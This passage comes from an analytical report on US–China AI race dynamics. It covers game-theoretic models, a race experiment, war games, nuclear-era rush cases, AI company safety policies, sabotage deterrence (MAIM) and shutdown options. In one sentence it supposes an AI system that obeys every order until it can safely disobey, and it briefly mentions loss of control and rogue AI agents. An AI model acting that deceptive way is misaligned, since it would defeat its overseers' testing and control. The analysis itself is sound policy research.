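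The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race because the winner would dominate the world. They can't easily claim both that the advantage would be decisive and that China would wait while America got it. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, the advantage is not decisive, and the reasons to race and to attack both become weaker. The argument also has less force against a government that only wants to avoid being defenseless, the reason Zhou Hongyi gave for a Chinese version of Mythos.

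The assumption that governments understand the danger is doubtful. A government that thinks d is close to zero will act as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true figure is 50%. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that disbelief in superintelligence could prevent a war but also lead governments to ignore the risk of losing control.

It is also uncertain whether a state racing alone would be as dangerous. Most of the models explain why two states that race each other neglect safety, but to decide which game applies, we also need to know the risk when only one races. A lone racer is under much less pressure and could spend months on testing, so its d might be well below that of two states in a close race. It might still be high if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found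 it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on this possibility. He wants America to build a large lead so that it can use part of that lead for safety work when the work becomes dangerous. Armstrong's formula supports this up to a point, because s = Δ/e rises with the lead and reaches complete safety when Δ equals e. Zilan Qian asks how large a lead would be enough, and under the formula a more hostile rival requires a larger one. But Armstrong and colleagues take the lead as given. If America and China both spend more to get ahead, the gap between them may not change, and neither would have any more time for safety.

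Rendall and colleagues object that the plan would require America to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The plan would also need a government willing to use its lead for safety. They note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would share human aims. The White House's June order on testing new models is some evidence of concern, but the order makes testing voluntary and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

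Katzke and Futerman show that a state can't count on a safe and uncontested victory, but they don't establish that mutual restraint is better for every government. Whether it is better depends on the risk of racing alone and on how much a government wants to win.

### What the models leave out

In Armstrong's model, each team does its own safety work and the others learn nothing from it. In practice, rival states can all use the same method for controlling an AI system, whichever of them discovered it. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research would improve the chances that whichever state finishes first can control what it has built, and that such cooperation might succeed even if other agreements fail. Stafford and colleagues caution that states may use a technology sooner if it is safer. In their model, though, shared safety work is most likely to help when the rivals are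 very hostile, which is also when they would find it hardest to arrange.

States could also trade knowledge for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published all their findings would slow to the pace that is best for all of them, because none could get ahead. But Gan points out that foreign rivals would also read the findings, and a government that considers its lead vital would probably refuse.

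Some of the work that makes an AI safer also makes it a better weapon, because militaries have little use for a system that ignores orders. We can add this to Armstrong's model by assuming that each unit of safety reduces performance by only k units, which changes the leader's choice to s = Δ/(ke). If k were 0.5, the leader in the example with e = 0.5 would choose 0.8 instead of 0.4. This overlap between safety and performance helps only with faults that show up in ordinary use. A system that obeyed every order until it could safely disobey would look like a success, and a state in a hurry would have little reason to keep testing it.

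The models also assume that every player knows the probability of disaster. A government is more likely to get estimates from officials and companies who disagree, and some of them will have careers or profits that depend on the answer. Its leaders also may not calculate the way the players in most of these models do. In Armstrong's model, the follower lets the leader win once overtaking is too risky, but the volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to take the unsafe option when they were behind.

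## Evidence that those who fall behind take more risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people's risk-taking in a race depends on the size of the danger, their own taste for gambling or their rival's behavior. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test on the rules.

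### The rules of the experiment

The software paired volunteers, and each played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

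Choosing unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had chosen unsafe in, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

From these rules we can calculate the average score in a nine-round race, which is the expected length:

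| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the groups where the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, two players did much better if both always chose safe moves than if both always chose unsafe ones. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one, and it had little downside even in the 90% group.

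### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, so that they couldn't later present a chance pattern as one they had predicted. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that a volunteer's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how often they chose the unsafe option in the race.

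The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, volunteers in both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and people in it chose unsafe 64% of the time, so the size of the risk made some difference. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, perhaps partly because the penalty for a single unsafe move was small.

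Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence, because a long enough search will find some patterns that arose by chance. The clearest pattern was that players copied reckless rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607) among players whose own last move had been safe. Such a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

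The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3. The p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if none existed, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out the player's first-round move. Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. In simpler versions of the analysis, which gave one average effect for all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to play unsafe than those who were ahead.

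The experiment gives fair evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by acting recklessly themselves, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Even the first result may not be causal. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures can't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

They also built a computer model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When this tendency was strong, the players who did best at a maximum risk of 10% always made unsafe moves. At 60%, the best players opened with an unsafe move and then copied their rival, and at 90% they opened with a safe move and then copied. But the model fitted the volunteers' behavior best when its players gave little weight to success. With those settings, a player would switch to a strategy worth 50 points more only 62% of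 the time, which suggests that much of the volunteers' behavior was close to random.

### Private risk and shared disaster

A setback in the experiment ruined only the player who took the risk, but an AI system that escaped control could ruin both sides. Suppose a shortcut raises a state's chance of winning a prize worth 100 by 25 percentage points, but carries a 20% chance of an accident in which the state would lose 100. The state expects to gain 25 and lose 20, so it takes the shortcut. If its rival would also lose 100 in the accident, the expected damage doubles to 40, but the state's own calculation doesn't change. People who behave sensibly when only they could be harmed may therefore take far too much risk when others could be harmed too.

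The experiment's rules also let a player with no hope of catching up collect an extra 1.4 points a round from unsafe moves with no risk of a setback, because setbacks only happened to players who won or tied. Trailing players may have made some of their unsafe moves for these points rather than out of fear of losing. In a race where an accident would hurt everyone, a state that was behind would have its own reason to avoid one. This could make it more careful than the volunteers were, unless it thought defeat would be as bad as the accident.

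### War games

War games resemble real decision-making more closely than clicking a button does. The best-known game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent states such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu that are trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a loose scenario exercise, and its designers made it a more structured tabletop game in 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from the first 30 events, which had between 3 and 70 participants.

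The game's lead facilitators, who include Ross Gruetzemacher and Shahar Avin, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They reported that races destabilized the imagined world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep intact. An independent party drew out these lessons by questioning the facilitators. The lessons are therefore experienced observers' judgments rather than counts of what players did, and they don't show how much more often the trailing team cut its safety work.

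RAND has run a larger series of games in which players advise the American president during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Most of the published results concern other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a biological threat. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that involved rogue AI agents.

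*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the scenario closest to an arms race. Players first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many players favored putting money into AI companies, relaxing energy regulations and letting the companies use sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more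 aggressive action, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

The players disagreed even though they all faced the same Chinese program and the same claim by an American company that it had already reached AGI. Their country's position in the race therefore didn't fully determine their views, and their beliefs about AI mattered a great deal. America was also not clearly behind in this scenario, given the company's claim. For some players, the prospect of losing the lead was reason enough to accept more risk.

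Role-play can predict real decisions better than expert opinion, at least in ordinary disputes. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties had decided. Groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 62% of the time, compared with 32% for experts in game theory and 28% for guessing. But those were mostly familiar kinds of dispute with a short list of possible answers, and nobody can check a game about superintelligence against a real outcome. In the RAND games, a simulated national security adviser also led the discussion and staff presented options, and both could steer a group. The players' arguments are therefore more useful evidence than how often they chose each option.

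### Plutonium at Mayak

The Soviet Union was behind in the nuclear race, and managers at its Mayak plutonium works in the southern Urals knowingly exposed workers to danger to save time. In 1946 the government had ordered a bomb ready for testing by the start of 1948, but the reactor that would make the plutonium only started up in June 1948. In January 1949, corrosion and leaks forced the staff to shut it down. They did not have enough uranium to replace the fuel, so to avoid a much longer delay they pulled about 39,000 radioactive pieces of fuel out of the reactor, sorted through them and put the usable ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, joined in the sorting and received a dangerous dose. Workers at the reactor received an average of almost one sievert of radiation that year, more than forty times the annual limit that most countries now set.

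The people who made this choice recorded that the schedule was one of their reasons. The more notorious harm at Mayak is harder to explain by a deadline. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant released about 76 million cubic meters of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. About 28,000 people lived along its banks, and the government eventually moved about 7,500 of them. But roughly 95% of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951, after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. The rush for a first bomb may explain why the plant opened with so little waste storage, but it can't explain why the dumping continued after the test, although the government was still in a hurry to build more bombs.

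Ignorance also played a part. Some releases were accidental, and officials didn't learn how badly they had contaminated the river until they surveyed it in 1951. In September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. That disaster is harder to attribute to the race, because the Soviet Union had by then had nuclear weapons for eight years.

The United States also took safety risks while leading the nuclear race. Its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, made most of its radioactive iodine releases in 1945. To deliver plutonium quickly, the plant processed fuel before the iodine in it had time to decay. American officials knew by then that Germany had no bomb, so a state in a hurry may take such risks even when it is ahead.

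### The fire at Windscale

The British government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, and it hurried because it feared that an international ban on nuclear tests would come into force before it could test one. The weapons program needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Engineers made it in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, which Britain had built to make plutonium. They put cartridges of lithium and magnesium into the reactors. To get more tritium, they later put more of the metal in each cartridge and less protective aluminum around it.

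On 7 October 1957 the operators of one reactor began routinely heating its graphite to safely release energy that radiation had stored there. The next day they thought the release was dying out, so they heated the graphite again. By 10 October the reactor was on fire. The fire released radioactive iodine over the countryside, and the government banned the sale of milk from an area of about 500 square kilometers.

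William Penney, who led Britain's work on nuclear weapons, headed the official inquiry. It concluded within weeks that the second heating was too soon and too fast, and had probably burst at least one can of uranium fuel. It also found that the reactor's instruments were inadequate for the procedure. Neither finding listed the test deadline as a cause. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report secret, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public did not see it until 1988.

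Later accounts, including Lorna Arnold's official history, gave more attention to the demands of the weapons program. The records show that the government wanted tritium quickly and that engineers altered the cartridges to supply it. It is less clear that those changes caused the fire, because nobody has established whether a tritium cartridge or a can of uranium fuel burned first. Britain had also designed the reactors in the 1940s, before its engineers fully understood how graphite stores energy, so a fire might have happened even without the hydrogen bomb program.

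Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, four weeks after the fire. The expected ban came in late 1958, when Britain, America and the Soviet Union began a test moratorium. Britain's fear of running out of time was therefore reasonable, and negotiations over a ban helped to create the rush. A state that expects an agreement to freeze AI development might hurry in the same way before it takes effect.

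Mayak and Windscale show that governments have accepted serious risks to their own workers and citizens to keep a weapons program on schedule. We can't estimate from these two cases how often rushed programs end in disaster, because they are famous partly for the harm they caused, and historians write less about rushed projects that had no accident.

### What AI companies say they will do

Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI companies are already cutting corners on safety and security. Outsiders can't easily check how careful a company is, but some developers have written down what they would do if a rival were less careful.

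Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous models, has said that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

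This is a more cautious version of what the volunteers did when they answered an unsafe move with one of their own. Under the last condition, OpenAI could lower its standards toward those of a careless rival but should not fall below them. If every careful company had the same clause, one careless company could still lead all the others to lower their standards almost to its own. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions.

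The argument for the clause is that once a dangerous capability is freely available from one company, a second company's safeguards prevent less harm, because a criminal can use the first company's model. This argument works for misuse by customers, but it is much weaker for loss of control, since a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger whatever the first one did.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The first version, in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause in cases where Anthropic does not have a significant lead over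 its competitors.

Under the new rule, the company's willingness to stop depends on how far ahead it is, much as the leader's safety does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A careful company that stops while level with its rivals may hand the lead to less careful ones and then have less influence over how the technology develops. But if three companies with this rule were a month apart, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models had become. Each would also have to estimate its own lead, and a company that wanted to continue would have a reason to underestimate it.

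These documents show that two leading developers expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but not that either has skipped a particular test because of a rival. Both companies paused some of their training in 2026 after safety incidents. A company may loosen a rule because it turned out to be impractical, then cite competitors because that sounds better. Governments have published nothing comparable about their own AI programs, so a rival has to guess how a state would react to someone else's recklessness.

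## Sabotage and preventive attack

A follower that expects to lose the race could try to stop the leader's program instead of taking more risks with its own. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI program for this reason, so the evidence comes from theories of war, a much-debated 2025 proposal, and attacks on nuclear programs in the Middle East.

### Why a state might attack early

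A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a preemptive war because an enemy is about to attack. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually isn't.

A preventive war can break out even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would lose 20 by fighting, and today each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Next year the leader will have a decisive system, and the follower will have to accept whatever it is offered. The leader could promise the follower a permanent share of 40 and keep 60, which both would prefer to war. But once the system works, nothing forces the leader to keep its promise. The follower knows this, so it attacks now. James Fearon set out the general argument in 1995, and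 it doesn't require either state to be aggressive or mistaken. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) applies it to AI, arguing that Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States said a superintelligent system was only for peaceful purposes.

The follower also has a deadline, because an attack is useful only while the leader's system is unfinished or vulnerable. The follower may have to act on poor information or lose the chance. The leader can also have a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to deny rivals the advantages of AGI or to secure those advantages for themselves.

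Governments have considered preventive attacks and decided against them. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union about it. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligent system, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it. Each power should therefore expect the others to sabotage any attempt to build one alone. They call this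 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance and leave ordinary AI services alone. Hendrycks and colleagues' clearest example of a trigger is fully automated AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

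The response would start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see dangerous projects, can still disrupt them, and understand in advance what would provoke a response. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable. They also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

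"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that the great powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the buried center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

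### Delay or deterrence

A state may race despite the threat of sabotage if the worst it expects is to lose its project. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage works with probability s, the state expects to gain 100(1 − s) − 10, so it will go ahead unless s is above 90%. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a state also loses its program if it halts it to avoid sabotage.

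*Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that represents only its author's views, doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project, since developers can resume from an earlier saved version of a model. In the tabletop games the author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but spying, hacking and even bombing only slowed AI development. The author acknowledges that the sample is small. A threat strong enough to deter a determined state would probably have to include punishment beyond the AI project, and such punishment is far more likely to start a war.

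Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it ignored repeated warnings and fortified its program, others would know that its intentions were hostile. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might also push it toward safer ones. These benefits are real but much smaller than those of the stalemate the original proposal described.

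### Seeing the trigger in time

Automated research is hard to use as a trigger because AI takes over research gradually. The MIRI essay points out that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Once the automation was obvious, little time would be left to respond. The essay also describes MAIM's reasoning as circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

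Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But the share of a company's research done by AI is a matter of degree and may be hard for even the company to measure, whereas everyone can see a national blackout.

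David Abecassis, another critic, argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if necessary. MAIM can work only if progress falls within a fairly narrow range of speeds, because very fast progress gives rivals a strong reason to attack but no time to do it, while slow progress also gives them time to catch up, which weakens their reason to attack.

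Rivals may also attack a harmless project. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a dash to superintelligence. He also warns that rivals could miss a real dash, because better algorithms are harder to see than chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.

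Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 5% of the projects under observation are close to a decisive capability, and an intelligence agency flags 80% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 30% of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about 70% of the time.

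Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create the same fears without MAIM. They are partly right, but a government that had publicly committed itself to sabotage would find it harder to wait for better evidence. The MIRI essay would set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor this threshold more easily, but enforcing it would mean preventing advanced AI altogether.

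### Hidden programs and nuclear-armed targets

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker would find it easier, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most companies have poor security. Both claims may be true, since an attacker might find the main data center and interrupt a training run, but the leader could have copies of the weights elsewhere and continue on other chips.

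An attack on a nuclear power could also escalate. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large strikes on AI infrastructure. Small, covert attacks are harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, and they can grow into a larger conflict. Even a threat to respond in kind might fail, because a state that is behind could welcome damage to both programs, since the leader's is worth more.

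Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defense, arguing that a state that seeks total dominance is already the aggressor. The leading state would probably call its own program self-defense too. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it would help disguise sabotage. But a nervous leading state could also blame a rival for a fault in its own software.

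The threat of sabotage could also make the leader hurry. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that states will launch unsafe systems simply to stop a rival from launching one first.

Mueller writes that the leading state can discourage an attack by protecting its program, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for example by sharing technology or allowing more transparency. These approaches partly conflict, since fortifying a program makes it less reassuring to rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against whatever AI-enabled forces a rival develops. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on both sides staying vulnerable. Resilience should work better against a rival that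 would accept America finishing first, because one that expected to be conquered might attack before the protection was ready.

China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let America reach AGI first, steal what it can, and rely on using the technology better than America does. A successful attack would destroy the research that its spies were trying to copy. By the same reasoning, a follower becomes more likely to attack if the leader cuts off every way of catching up.

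### After the attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over the area, so Israel wanted to strike before Iraq loaded the fuel, and deadlines like this make preventive attacks tempting.

Israel's 1981 strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq's interest in a bomb grew. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the reactor had been poorly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq had not yet organized a serious weapons program. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. But by then it may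 have been only a few years away, and the outside world had missed most of the work. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

Israel had more lasting success in Syria, where it destroyed a secret reactor in September 2007. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help and never replaced it. An attack seems to work best when a program depends on one thing that its owner can't easily rebuild.

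### Sabotage and war in Iran

Attackers have used several of the steps in MAIM against Iran, a state determined to pursue its nuclear program. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The MIRI essay estimates that this was about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran replaced the destroyed machines and had about 19,000 installed by 2013. It made its largest cuts under a 2015 international agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

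Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the United States then struck the three main sites with bombers and submarine-launched missiles. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon's public estimate in July was one to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then restricted inspections, and in November the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not verify where the uranium was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, partly over the program.

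These attacks delayed the nuclear programs, but the attackers lost information about them and had to attack again. A delay of one or two years would matter more in AI, where it would exceed China's measured lag of several months and could put China ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were weaker than their attackers. Under MAIM, a follower may have to attack a stronger, nuclear-armed leader. In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, the Soviet Union hinted at striking its nuclear sites but did not do so.

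### A long wait or a short one

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she would prefer a faster race because uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to an attack. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long time for rivals to misjudge each other. She also thinks AGI could help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

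In a separate chapter, Miles Brundage sees more danger in speed than Kreps does. He says AI companies used to hold back some models for months of testing, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. Military AI systems might also react to each other so fast that a war began before any human could intervene. He adds that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop deterrence and learn to talk to each other, while a breakthrough in AI could change the balance of power within weeks.

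Which of them is right depends on how much a faster race would raise the yearly risk of war. In a hypothetical case, a 2% yearly risk over a 20-year wait would give a total risk of about 33%. Making the same progress in two years would lower that total only if the yearly risk stayed below about 18%. Kreps's argument can therefore hold even if a faster race raises the yearly risk somewhat.

Kreps also assumes that governments can roughly judge their rivals' progress from published tests or the amount of compute they use. She admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secret. Without that openness, a faster race would leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to resolve the uncertainty. The Cold War offers some support for putting openness before speed. From 1960, the United States could count Soviet missiles by satellite, and it soon found that the Soviet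 lead many Americans feared did not exist.

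## Stopping or slowing the leading program

A leading state that fears an attack or its own system could shut down its program. People who recommend a shutdown may mean any of four things, and a rival would probably react differently to each.

### What a shutdown would undo

| Act | What it stops | What the leader still has |
|---|---|---|
| Halting further training | Work on a more capable system | The current system, in full use |
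| Withdrawing the system from use | Harm from its use, and copying through its answers | The weights |
| Destroying weights and records | Theft and quick reuse of the system | Its chips, and what its staff remember |
| Keeping an ability to halt later | Nothing yet | Everything, plus a way to stop |

Halting training does little to calm a rival. If the leader's current system can already break into military networks, the rival is just as exposed after the halt. Withdrawing the system from use removes that threat for the moment and stops rivals from training their own models on the system's answers. But the leader loses whatever protection the system provided, and it could load the weights again within hours.

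Destroying the weights goes further, because spies can't steal them afterward. But the leader would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy. It could also train the system again, probably faster than the first time, because its staff would remember which method worked. South Africa took apart its six atomic bombs and destroyed the plans before it admitted in 1993 that it had built them. It kept the enriched uranium, and its engineers still knew how to build the bombs.

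A government can prepare to halt its AI later without undoing any of its program now. It would set up the monitoring, legal authority and backup systems needed to switch the AI off quickly. Without these, a state whose army and power grid had come to depend on the AI might be unable to stop using it.

After any of these acts, rivals still know from the leader's success that the capability is possible, and they keep any copies they have stolen. Restraint therefore gives rivals the least help if it comes before anyone has shown that the capability is possible. The United States was in that position in 1949, when it was deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb.

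### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash program. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it.

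They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But its power had no obvious upper limit, so they expected it to kill civilians on a vast scale. Making the tritium they thought it needed would also use reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Six of the eight wrote that America should never build it. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from trying, and that America could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if the Soviet Union ever used such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted America to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought America could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

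Supporters of the bomb included Edward Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They doubted that Stalin would hold back and thought it would be intolerable if only he had the weapon. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners sided with Oppenheimer. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. According to a State Department official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that America had no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

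Most historians doubt that Stalin would have matched American restraint. Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen bomb designs since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. David Holloway also thinks restraint would not have stopped them. Truman's announcement may still have hurried them, because the Soviet government ordered a full program less than four weeks later. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised President Kennedy, regretted that nobody had tried to negotiate a ban on testing the weapon, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

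Herbert York, a physicist who directed a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* that waiting would have been fairly safe for America. In November 1952 America tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, powerful enough to destroy almost any target. York thought that if America had waited for the first Soviet test that used some fusion, in August 1953, it could still have had a full hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, in 1955.

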